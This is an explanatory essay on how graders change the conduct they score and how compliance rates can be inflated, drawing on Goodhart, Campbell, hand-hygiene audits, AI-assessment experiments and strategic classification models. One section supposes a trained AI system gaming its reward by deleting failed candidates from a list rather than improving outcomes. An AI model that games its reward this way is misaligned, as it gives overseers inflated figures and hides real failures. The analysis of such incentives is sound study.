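# How a Grader of People Changes the Conduct It Grades, and How Compliance Can Be Manufactured

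## What a grader does, and four ways its compliance figures can rise

A grader is a person, institution or AI system that scores people's conduct. Examples include driving examiners, tax inspectors, credit bureaus, school inspectorates, and software that rates delivery drivers or flags abusive posts. Graders exist because somebody wants people to do something that is hard to observe directly, such as driving safely or paying the tax they owe, and a score is the closest available measure of it. People who know about a score often behave differently because of it, a problem that economists, sociologists and, since about 2020, machine-learning researchers have studied. The grader may also benefit from a good result regardless of what produced it.

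The driving test has all the parts. The examiner is the grader and the candidates are the people graded. What the public cares about, the quality of interest, is whether a candidate can drive among other people without hurting them. No examiner can see that directly. The examiner sees half an hour or so on a few roads and turns it into a score, say a mark out of 100. The standard is the rule or cut-off that decides which scores count as compliance, so with a pass mark of 70 a candidate on 70 complies and a candidate on 69 does not. The compliance rate is the share of the people counted whose score meets the standard:

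compliance rate = (people counted whose score meets the standard) ÷ (people counted)

Someone decides both the cut-off and who is counted. Times Higher Education's *Standards of intelligence* gives the example of a driving test that requires a lap of Silverstone within two seconds of Lewis Hamilton's best, which about 99% of candidates would fail. Real tests are easier, and what they should require changes over time because modern cars take less mechanical skill to handle safely than cars of 40 years ago, while crowded roads probably require better peripheral vision.

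### A hundred candidates

Suppose 100 people take the test and 60 pass. For simplicity, assume the test is accurate at first, so the 60 who pass can drive safely and the 40 who fail cannot. The compliance rate is 60%, and it can rise to 80% in four ways.

Twenty of the forty who failed may learn to drive. Or twenty may memorise the examiner's roads, or pad a logbook of practice hours that counts towards the mark, and drive no better anywhere else. The testing office may lower the cut-off until twenty more pass. Or it may stop counting 25 of those who failed, perhaps by listing them as withdrawn, which leaves 60 passes among 75 people.

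| What happened | Compliance rate | People who can drive safely | People who passed but cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60/100 = 60% | 60 | 0 |
| Twenty learn | 80/100 = 80% | 80 | 0 |
| Twenty dress up their record | 80/100 = 80% | 60 | 20 |
| The cut-off drops | 80/100 = 80% | 60 | 20 |
| The office leaves out 25 failures | 60/75 = 80% | 60 | 0 |

Only learning serves the rule's purpose. The other three are manufactured compliance, meaning a rise in the compliance rate that does not come from more people doing what the rule was for. The term describes where a rise came from and does not imply that anyone was dishonest. An office may have good reason to relax a needlessly strict cut-off, or to strike out candidates who really did move abroad, but the higher rate is still no evidence that more people drive well. The consequences also differ. Memorised routes and a lower cut-off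 put twenty unsafe drivers on the road, whereas leaving people out of the count puts none there and only makes the office look better. Leaving people out is also the easiest method to push to the limit, because striking out all forty failures gives a rate of 100% with no change in anyone's driving.

Real figures will usually mix the four. If 5 people learn to drive, 5 memorise the route, a slightly lower cut-off lets through 2 more and the office drops 10 who failed, then 72 of 90 pass, which is 80% again, and 65 people can drive. Researchers call dressing up "gaming", as opposed to improvement, and an observer who has only the scores cannot tell the two apart.

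### Goodhart, Campbell, Strathern and Merton

Several well-known sentences about this kind of trouble now circulate as if they were interchangeable. They make different claims.

In the early 1970s central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country chose the measure of money that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income in money terms. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) called the experience in Britain, where the authorities had changed their approach in 1971, "troublesome and at times unhappy". The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of the breakdown, but it seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in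 Sydney in 1975, Goodhart therefore remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

He has since called this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. It means only that a relationship between two quantities weakens when someone tries to use it for control, not that anyone cheated or that the economy got worse. There is also a simpler explanation for part of what Goodhart saw. If a bank picks the steadiest-looking of several noisy relationships, that steadiness will be partly luck, and the relationship will tend to be less steady afterwards even if nobody reacts to the target.

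Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist concerned with evaluating public programmes, went further than Goodhart. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976; journal version, Campbell, 1979) proposed two "pessimistic laws", which later writers combine as Campbell's law. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the number, and the more likely its use is "to distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. Corruption of the number is roughly what Goodhart described, but Campbell added a motive for it. He also added the damage to the policing or teaching being measured, which Goodhart's sentence does not mention.

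One of Campbell's cases was the police clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could fail to record a complaint, or record it only once they had solved it, which works like leaving 25 failed candidates out of the count. The pressure also affected the courts, where a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries, many of which, according to the research Campbell relied on, he had probably not committed. In Texarkana, schools paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. When employment offices rated staff by the number of people placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people most in need.

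Campbell supported the idea that figures become more corrupt the more they are used to make decisions by comparing Chicago's vote count with its census. The vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while the census had until recently decided little. The comparison is suggestive, and Campbell described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal". His evidence shows in some detail that the mechanism exists, but not how often it operates or how large the distortion usually is.

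Most people know a shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Goodhart treats it as a restatement of his own idea, but it omits his hedge ("will tend to") and the statistical relationship. Strathern's own example was different again. The more everyone expects an upper-second-class degree, the less it distinguishes one student from another. Honest effort can cause this. If all hundred candidates learn to drive, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and the rule has fully achieved its purpose. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note how widely later writers have interpreted the original, and they distinguish several failures that share its name.

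The American sociologist Robert Merton had described something close to the reverse a generation earlier. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells the story of a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin it. A self-fulfilling prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation" and sets off behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true". The prophet can then cite events as proof of having been right all along, a situation Merton called a "reign of error".

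Merton's serious case was the American trade unions that excluded Black workers, saying they were strikebreakers. Many of these workers were unemployed after the First World War and shut out of a large range of jobs, so they could hardly refuse work from an employer whose regular staff were on strike. Union members then took their strikebreaking as confirmation. Merton argued that the exclusion came first because Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where unions had since admitted Black workers.

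A footnote in the same essay describes the counterpart, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that makes the prophecy false. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) give a present-day example in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. A navigation system predicts the fastest way home from a concert, many drivers take it, and the road jams. Because nobody in this example manipulates a measure, they do not treat performative prediction (prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts) as another name for Goodhart's law.

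These problems differ in what a check would reveal. When a regularity has collapsed in Goodhart's sense, a careful grader can notice that the test scores no longer agree with fresh evidence such as crash records. When people have corrupted an indicator, an auditor can look for whoever stood to gain. But a self-fulfilling prophecy passes the obvious check, which is to compare the forecast with the results. An examiner who expects candidates from one district to fail, and therefore gives them late appointments and little feedback, will find that they do fail and become more confident in the forecast.

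### Who responds and who gains

In his recollection, Goodhart notes that people subject to a target adjust their behaviour to meet it. He takes this to be the core of the Lucas critique, an argument in economics that a change of policy alters the behaviour on which forecasts of its effects depend. He also makes a point that his famous sentence leaves out, which is that the officials who set the target are under pressure too and often have "an incentive to show that their targets are met". He says they can change their own conduct, or choose not to intervene when they notice someone manipulating the outcome, and then claim a success.

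How people respond to being graded is a separate question from what the grader gains from their response. Candidates will memorise the test route even when the examiner is on a fixed salary and gains nothing from it. A testing office whose budget rises with its pass rate can lower the cut-off or shorten the list without candidates doing anything differently. These two problems need different remedies. Changing the route every week deals with memorising but not with the office's gain from a higher pass rate. A flat budget removes that gain, though the route stays as easy to memorise as before. The combination of both problems is worst, because the office that ought to catch the memorising then profits from it.

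### Reward, loss and incentive in a trained system

What it means to gain is clear for an office with a budget but needs explaining for an AI system. A machine-learning model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them to make some other number smaller or larger.

A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the right answer. Kehrenberg and colleagues write it as ℓ(z; θ), the loss of a model with parameters θ on a piece of data z. Ordinary training adjusts θ to minimize the average loss over the data. For a model that predicts whether candidates will pass, a common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If a candidate passes, the loss is about 0.11 if the model had put the chance of a pass at 90%, 0.69 if it had put it at 50%, and 2.30 if it had put it at 10%.

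A reward is a number, usually attached to the result of an action, that training makes larger. If developers use the compliance rate as the reward for a system that schedules lessons, sets the cut-off and maintains the list of candidates, training increases how often the system takes the actions that tended to come before high rates.

Such a system has an incentive to do something if doing it would raise the reward, or lower the loss, used in training. This can be true even if the system does not want a high rate, or anything else. With the hundred candidates, the reward is 0.80 whether twenty people learn or the office's list loses 25 names, so the reward does not favour learning. If lessons take months and deleting names takes a second, a training process that comes across both will tend to settle on deleting names.

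An incentive in this sense produces the behaviour only if the system has some action that affects the people, the cut-off or the list, happens to try that action during training, and the effect shows up in the number that training uses. A model trained once on a fixed file of last year's results cannot meet the last condition, because its predictions cannot change the file. If its developers deploy it and keep retraining it on the new results, its past predictions may have shaped those results, so the condition can hold.

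## How people change when they know they are being graded

Social scientists use the term reactivity for a change in conduct that happens because people know someone is measuring them. For example, a driving candidate might check the mirrors every few seconds during the test, guessing that the examiner is looking for this, and far less often on the way home. The candidate hasn't cheated, but reactivity can make a score misleading even if the grader is honest and has nothing to gain. How misleading the score is depends on how long the change lasts and whether people guessed correctly what the grader was looking for.

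### Hospital staff and the visible auditor

Hospitals are a good place to measure reactivity because electronic dispensers can record how often staff clean their hands when nobody is watching. Hospitals usually check hand hygiene by sending an auditor to count how often staff clean their hands when the rules call for it. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (Srigley et al., 2014) tested this method on two units of a Canadian hospital. (The "Hawthorne effect" is an older name for reactivity to an observer.) For eight months, an electronic system recorded every use of soap and hand rub and tracked where the auditors were. *Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible* (Medical Xpress, 2014) reports that the staff knew researchers would use the data but did not know what question they were studying. The auditors, who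 wore white coats and did not announce themselves, did not know the question either.

Staff used dispensers within an auditor's sight 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times an hour for dispensers out of sight over the same period. The visible dispensers had averaged 1.07 uses an hour in the week before. In the one to five minutes before auditors arrived, the rate was only 1.50, which suggests that they had not simply turned up at busy moments. The rate did not change significantly inside patient rooms, which auditors seldom entered.

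Dispenser counts alone can't give a compliance rate because they leave out how often staff should have cleaned their hands. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* used sensors that also detected these occasions in two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo. The sensors recorded 70.6% compliance with human observers present and 40.3% (10,642 of 26,421 occasions) without them. Some of the difference may come from the hours covered, since the sensors ran day and night.

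An auditor's figure can therefore be accurate for the minutes the auditor watched but far too high for the whole week. Publishing it as the hospital's rate leaves out the unwatched hours, which has much the same effect as leaving failed candidates out of the count.

It also matters who is watching. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, had a trained student observe staff in a German intensive care unit, and the student recorded 70% adherence. A well-known hygiene specialist had consistently recorded 80 to 85% in the same unit over the years. Hand cleaning fell back to its earlier level as soon as a session ended. Rahe and colleagues estimate adherence without an observer at about 53%, which is 24% below the observed figure. However, the averages they report, 3.9 hand cleanings per patient per hour with an observer and 2.6 without, differ by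 a third, which would give about 47%. They conclude that more training is unlikely to help, since the staff already knew what to do and did it when watched.

Staff also warn each other when they are being observed. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, one infection-control worker described a nurse going to tell colleagues in a patient's room, "Oh, they’re out there observing. Wash your hands."

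Knowing what an observer hopes to see does not always change how people behave. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people an experiment's hypothesis did not alter its results. The size of the reaction has to be measured in each setting.

### Guessing what an AI values

A nurse knows what a hygiene auditor wants, but job applicants assessed by an AI system usually have to guess. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that many make the same guess. Across twelve studies with 13,342 participants, people stressed their analytical side and played down their intuition when they thought an AI, rather than a person, would assess them. The paper calls this the AI assessment effect and attributes it to a common belief that AI rewards logic and neglects feeling.

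In Study 1, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers told a random half that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the other half that a person would. Participants then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" from 1 to 7. The AI group scored higher on the analytical statements (6.00 against 5.59) and lower on the intuitive ones (4.20 against 4.82). The gap on the analytical statements was 0.44 standard deviations, a measure known as Cohen's d. At that size, a random person from the AI group would score higher on these statements than a random person from the other group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

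| Study | People | Setting | Result under AI, compared with a human assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 278 | Real job applications on the freelancing site Upwork | More analytical, 4.41 against 4.02 (d = 0.25) |
| 1 | 513 | Imagined college application | More analytical (d = 0.44), less intuitive (d = 0.43) |
| 2 | 1,166 | Imagined job application | More analytical (d = 0.30) |
| 3 | 1,138 | Imagined assessment, two sessions | More analytical in the first session (d = 0.26) |
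| 4 | 1,789 | Real selection for a research pool | Median rank total 16 against 18 (r = 0.11) |
| 5a | 2,321 | Real selection for a research pool | 18 against 20 (r = 0.10) |
| 5b | 2,370 | Real selection for a research pool | 19 against 20 (r = 0.06) |
| 6 | 2,330 | Real selection for a research pool | 18 against 20 (r = 0.15) |

Studies 1 to 3 were hypothetical, so participants had nothing at stake. Four further replications also relied on self-reports of how people would approach a task, with effect sizes from d = 0.22 to d = 0.72. The pilot involved real applicants, but their assignment may not have been random.

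From Study 4 onwards, participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well they described them, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they joined a pool of research participants. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they all come first, 26 if they all come last and 18 for an even mix, so a lower total means a more analytical self-description. The r values in the table correspond to a d of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, so the effect persists with real stakes but is small. In Study 6, a third group learned that an AI would handle the early stages and a human would make the final decision. Their median total was 19, between the other two.

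The first evidence that a belief drives the effect comes from Study 1, where participants also rated how far their assessor put analytical qualities first. The average rating was 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human. Goergen and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference passes through an intermediate step. Facing an AI raised the belief by 1.61 points, and each extra point of belief went with 0.18 more points on the analytical statements. The product of these two figures accounts for about 0.30 of the 0.41-point gap. But people who see themselves as analytical may also be more likely to think that an AI values analytical qualities, so this calculation alone cannot show that the belief is a cause.

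Studies 5a and 5b therefore changed what participants believed about the algorithm. In 5a, some participants had to write down why their expectations about it might be wrong, and their median total rose from 18 to 20, the same as for a human assessor. In 5b, the instructions called it a "misjudgment" to think that algorithms cannot process emotions and intuition. Participants who read this had a median of 21, describing themselves as less analytical than people facing a human assessor did. More people dropped out of the groups with a writing task (196 in Study 5a, against 27 and 28 in the other two groups), so the groups are not perfectly comparable. Even so, changing participants' beliefs about the algorithm changed how they described themselves to it.

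In Study 3, people who described themselves with no assessor in view averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for those facing a human assessor and 5.85 for those facing an AI. Goergen and colleagues then considered a hypothetical employer who accepts only people scoring above 6. This employer would accept 27% of participants if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. That figure probably overstates the effect, because answers given days apart also vary by chance, so some people would cross the cut-off even if the assessor stayed the same. But an employer who switched to AI assessment and saw more applicants clear such a cut-off could easily conclude that the applicants had become more analytical.

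In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), de Bellis goes further, saying "We become what we believe AI wants to see". The studies measured how people described themselves on one or two occasions, so they are evidence about how people present themselves, not about lasting changes of character.

Reactivity can also change who chooses to be graded. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human-AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, found that fewer people applied when a large language model took part in the evaluation, with a larger drop among women. Women who avoided competition received the strongest evaluations of any group under pure AI assessment, yet they applied least often. A pass rate among applicants would leave out the people who stayed away.

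### Working for an AI judge

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested whether people change their work as well as their self-descriptions. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs. 103 workers knew that a graduate would judge their captions, and 105 knew that ChatGPT would. Both groups had the same criteria (interesting, effortful and accurate) and earned a $1 bonus for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. Because the number of bonuses was fixed, expecting a lenient judge gave workers no reason to make less effort.

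Workers writing for ChatGPT wrote longer captions than the other group (251 characters on average, against 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds, against 94). They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% in the other group. The researchers treat pasting as a sign that workers used outside tools, including AI.

ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded all the captions for quality, out of 9. ChatGPT gave higher marks to the captions written for a human (6.32 against 6.05), while the students slightly preferred those written for ChatGPT (5.07 against 4.97). Length explains much of this disagreement. The students gave about one extra point per 100 characters, so the extra 22 characters in the captions written for ChatGPT should have raised their marks by about 0.22 points, but they scored only 0.10 higher. For captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and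 the students rated those written for ChatGPT lower, by 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation. Pasting does not explain this, because pasted captions tended to get higher marks.

Whether the employer lost out depends on whether the comparison holds caption length fixed. Workers responded to the AI judge partly by changing the length of their captions, and a company that buys captions as delivered has no reason to adjust for that. By the students' unadjusted marks, such a company would have received slightly better captions from the ChatGPT group. The study found lower quality for a given length, which matters most to an employer who wants careful work and has no use for more text.

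Almog and colleagues suggest that people writing for a human kept their captions short because they assumed human readers like concision. If so, they were wrong, because an extra 100 characters earned twice as much from the students as from ChatGPT. The experiment did not directly test whether the workers assumed this, but the explanation fits what happened when Goergen and colleagues changed people's beliefs about an AI assessor. Unlike an AI system in training, which adapts to the reward it receives, people adapt to the reward they expect. A grader can therefore change people's behavior in ways it never rewarded, and an auditor who inspected only the scoring rule would not find the cause.

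### Law schools and their rankings

The people graded in these experiments had little time to reorganise their lives around a score, but American law schools have had decades to adapt to the annual rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. In *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Sauder (2007) examined how the schools responded, drawing largely on interviews with administrators and faculty. They identified two mechanisms.

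One way rankings change law schools is through what Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy. Many schools' overall scores are so close that the differences mean little, but a ranked list gives them distinct places. Strong applicants then choose the higher-ranked school, so it has stronger students the next year. Part of the ranking comes from surveys that ask academics and lawyers to rate schools. Few of them know many schools well, so the previous year's ranking can influence their answers. Universities may also use the rankings to decide how much money their law schools get. Schools also change themselves to fit the definition of a good law school used by the magazine that ranks them, which makes the definition more accurate than it was when the magazine chose it.

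The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on a common scale. A school that trains local lawyers and one that trains future professors have different purposes, but the list shows only that one is 30 places below the other. The list leaves out whatever does not fit the scale and makes every school compete with every other. It also changes what people inside a school argue about, so that a dean who once had to defend the school's mission now has to explain why it fell four places.

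Espeland and Sauder describe schools spending more on scholarships for applicants with high admission-test scores and on brochures for the people who fill in the surveys. Careers staff had to track down graduates to record whether they had jobs, which left less time for advising students. Some schools gamed the figures, but much of the change involved no deception. The formula gave no marks for brochures, but schools printed them because they believed brochures would sway the people surveyed. Interviews are good evidence of how administrators reasoned, but they cannot establish how much the rankings changed spending.

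In *Reverse engineering and emotional attachments as mechanisms mediating the effects of quantification*, Espeland (2016) added two mechanisms. People work backwards from a ranking to find out what would improve it, and they become emotionally attached to the numbers.

### Whether disclosing the criteria helps

If people guess wrongly about what a grader values, one remedy is to tell them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2026), in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, an article for managers reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, recommend "radical transparency" about what an AI assessor evaluates. They distinguish this from merely announcing that an AI will do the assessing, which leaves people to guess and makes the AI assessment effect more likely.

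Studies 5a and 5b support the recommendation up to a point, because changing people's beliefs removed the analytical slant. But participants in 5b overshot toward intuition, which suggests they were now tailoring their answers to what they had just heard. Disclosure may give people a more accurate idea of what the grader wants without making them describe themselves more honestly. It would also do little in the hospital wards, where staff already knew the rules and followed them more often when observed.

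People may also doubt that the grader will keep to the criteria it announces. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. An HR specialist's evaluation would help decide who got further work at double the pay. Every worker knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate the worker was likely to be in another session with the same AI help. Some workers also knew that the specialist would see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. These workers switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others, and were less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%). Telling workers that the specialist had heard about their strong track record did not help.

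Their suspicion was reasonable. Almog later had returning workers evaluate one another and tied their pay to the accuracy of the worker they were paired with. The evaluators still marked people down for using AI, and accepting three more of its recommendations lowered a worker's evaluation slightly more than one wrong answer did. Publishing a criterion corrects people's guesses only if they believe it, and these evaluators did not follow it.

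The standard argument against disclosing how a score is calculated is that it helps people game the score. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) gives the examples of Fair Isaac Corporation, which keeps its exact credit-scoring formula secret, and Google, which keeps changing its secret search-ranking rules. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) measured the effect of disclosure in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Their app predicted users' characteristics from how they used their phones, and paid them if it classified them in a specified way. One message offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified the user as a high earner. When the researchers disclosed the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard models fell by 23% on average.

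They also built a model that allowed for gaming, and disclosure reduced its performance by only about 8%. They had first paid people to change particular phone habits, which showed how hard each was to fake. Sending more texts, for instance, is easier than getting other people to call. The model relied less on the habits that were easy to change. Formal models of gaming, covered in the next section, make the same trade-off explicit. The experiment was a hard test for disclosure because sending more texts does not make anyone richer, so every change people made for the reward was gaming.

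How people respond to being graded depends largely on what the grader reveals. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosure seriously increases harmful gaming only if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the measure tracks what matters loosely enough to leave "wiggle room", and that people can change the characteristic in question. A driving test office can safely tell candidates that examiners pay close attention to junctions, because candidates will prepare by practising junctions, but if it publishes the test route, they can memorise it.

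## Telling gaming from real improvement

At first, computer scientists modelling how people respond to a published scoring rule assumed that every response was gaming, and asked how a grader could still pass the right people. Researchers later asked when a scoring rule makes people better at what it is supposed to measure.

### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem its standard form. In one of its examples, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school starts selecting pupils by the number of books in their homes, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

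The model is a game with two moves. The grader publishes a rule, and each person then changes their features (the facts about them that the rule uses) if passing is worth more to them than the change costs. The grader knows these costs and chooses the rule with the response in mind. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other reacts. If f(x′) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing one's features from x to x′, a person chooses the x′ that makes f(x′) − c(x, x′) largest. The grader wants to classify as many people as possible correctly, and the correct result for each person depends on the features they had before they changed anything.

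Suppose 50 candidates have true marks of 50 to 99, one on each mark, and the 30 with marks of 70 or more can drive safely. Each candidate gains 1 from passing and loses 0.1 for every point of feigned score. If the cut-off is 70, a candidate on 64 loses 0.6 by feigning the missing points and comes out 0.4 ahead. A candidate on 60 breaks even, and we assume that people who break even go ahead. A candidate on 59 would lose 1.1, so doesn't feign. Everyone from 60 up therefore passes, which is 80% of the candidates, although only 60% can drive safely.

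The office can work out that nobody will feign more than 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 points, so it can raise the cut-off by 10, to 80. Candidates on 69 or less then give up, and the 30 safe drivers pass. The pass rate drops from 80% to 60% because the unsafe drivers who gamed the old cut-off no longer pass. Nobody's driving has changed, and 60% is the true share of safe drivers. However, the ten safe drivers on 70 to 79 now have to feign points to pass, at a cost of between 0.1 and 1 each.

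| Cut-off | True marks of those who pass | Pass rate | Unsafe drivers who pass | Safe drivers who fail | Average cost of a pass to the 30 safe drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 to 99 | 80% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 65 to 99 | 70% | 5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 80 | 70 to 99 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 85 | 75 to 99 | 50% | 0 | 5 | 0.40 |

Real graders use many features, and the difficulty of finding the best rule then depends on how the costs of changing those features are structured. Hardt and colleagues focus on separable costs, where each set of features has a cost and moving from one set to another costs the difference. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. The grader's best rule then accepts everyone whose features would cost enough to produce, with a cut-off that allows for how much people will spend to change them. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close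 to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

### Who pays for a stricter cut-off

The last column of the table shows the social burden, a measure from *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018). It is the average minimum that people who deserve to pass would have to spend to pass. The paper proves that, when higher true quality is always more expensive to reach, any grader who becomes more accurate by accounting for gaming also increases this burden. In the example, moving the cut-off from 70 to 80 removes all ten errors but raises the burden from 0 to 0.18. Raising it beyond 80 increases both the errors and the burden.

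Social burden includes people who would rather fail than pay. Braverman and Garg, in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), instead count what deserving people actually spend. That total is 5.5 at both the 80 and 85 cut-offs, because the five safe drivers whom the stricter cut-off shuts out spend nothing. Social burden rises from 5.5 to 12 because it includes those five drivers.

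Milli and colleagues argue that graders should often settle somewhere between ignoring gaming and eliminating it. If a disaster relief agency makes its test too strict, it will burden people who can't produce more evidence of need, but if it makes the test too easy, people who don't need the money will use it up.

The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose a second group of candidates has the same true marks, but each point they feign adds 0.2 to their burden, perhaps because they have less money or less inside knowledge. With the cut-off at 80, their average burden is 0.37, twice that of the first group. Those on 70 to 74 fail because the burden of feigning enough points would exceed the value of a pass, even though they drive as well as people in the first group who pass.

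A gap can also appear when costs are equal. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the cut-off to guard against gaming therefore burdens creditworthy Black borrowers more than creditworthy white borrowers. The scores are real, but Milli and colleagues assumed the cost of raising a score by one point, so the study shows the direction of the effect and not its size in dollars.

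All of this assumes the extra points are fake. If the candidates who scored 60 to 69 had reached 70 by learning to drive, the original cut-off would have passed 40 safe drivers out of 50, and raising it would have been a mistake.

### Effort on the wrong task

Economists had studied effort much earlier, in work on pay. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) modeled workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. Their model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

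A driving instructor might spend 20 hours a week on manoeuvres that the test covers and 20 on night driving, which it leaves out. An hour of either is equally tiring. On a flat salary, the instructor has no financial reason to prefer either and may well split the time according to what pupils need. If the instructor gets a bonus for each pass, however small, an hour on the test manoeuvres pays better, and an instructor who cared only about money would drop night driving altogether. Instructors who respond more strongly to bonuses cut more of their pupils' night driving.

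The instructor in this example hasn't gamed anything. Pupils do get better at the manoeuvres, and an auditor who retested them would confirm it. The damage is to a skill that nobody measured, so checking whether the scores are honest would not reveal it.

Holmström and Milgrom's result supports weaker rewards for the measured task, or none. MIT Sloan's report on Holmström's Nobel lecture uses the example of teachers whose salaries depend mainly on test scores. But a flat salary gives no reward for extra effort on anything, and it works only if people will do a reasonable job without a bonus. In the lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes moving from models focused narrowly on pay for performance to ones in which firms also use many non-financial means to direct effort.

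### What a scoring rule can and cannot bring about

A grader can sometimes direct effort by combining measures. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) model a person who divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. The grader sees only the features that effort produces. Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers from the internet. Studying raises both the test mark and the homework mark, while cheating raises only the test mark and copying only the homework mark.

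Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only one of the marks counted, an hour of cheating or copying would raise it more than an hour of study. But if the teacher weights the two marks equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. If marks rise in proportion to effort, studying is the best choice as long as the weight on the test is between one third and two thirds.

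Now suppose an hour of study adds only 1 point to each mark. The student can replace it with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 20 minutes left over. No choice of weights will make this student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition for the example is that the teacher can get the student to spend all their effort on studying only if

(test points from study ÷ test points from cheating) + (homework points from study ÷ homework points from copying) ≥ 1

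With the original numbers the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33. With the weaker effect of study it is 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67.

They prove a general version of this. A grader can't bring about a kind of effort if people can swap it for other actions that produce features at least as good with less effort. If no such swap exists, a weighted sum of the features is enough, and more complicated formulas don't help, provided that better features never lower a person's score. A teacher in the hopeless case therefore has to change something other than the formula. If strict supervision of the test cut the return on an hour of cheating from 3 points to 1, the sum would rise to 1.33, and giving the test more than two thirds of the weight would make studying the best choice again.

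The result also suggests how to choose a new measure. If a review site ranks restaurants by their ratings, they have a reason to buy good reviews, and if it ranks them by visits, they have a reason to pay people to turn up. Better food raises both figures, so using both makes improving the food more attractive relative to either trick. But the site has to know this in advance, since Kleinberg and Raghavan assume a grader who knows how each kind of effort affects each feature and which kinds are worth encouraging.

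### A causal definition

Whether an action is worth encouraging depends on what it causes. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) gives the example of a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants notice and contribute more. This improves their skill if contributing makes people better engineers, but not if good engineers merely tend to contribute. The company's past records could look the same in both cases.

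Miller and colleagues define improvement by the effect on the outcome. A response is an improvement if it changes the outcome itself for the better, and gaming if it changes only the prediction. For a whole population facing a rule f, they write

I(f) = average outcome after people respond to f − average outcome before

and say that the rule incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Suppose 60 of 100 candidates can drive and the test office publishes its rule. If five more learn to drive and fifteen memorise the route, the pass rate rises by 20 percentage points and I(f) is 0.05. The rule counts as incentivising improvement even though three quarters of the rise is manufactured, so the size of I(f) matters as well as its sign.

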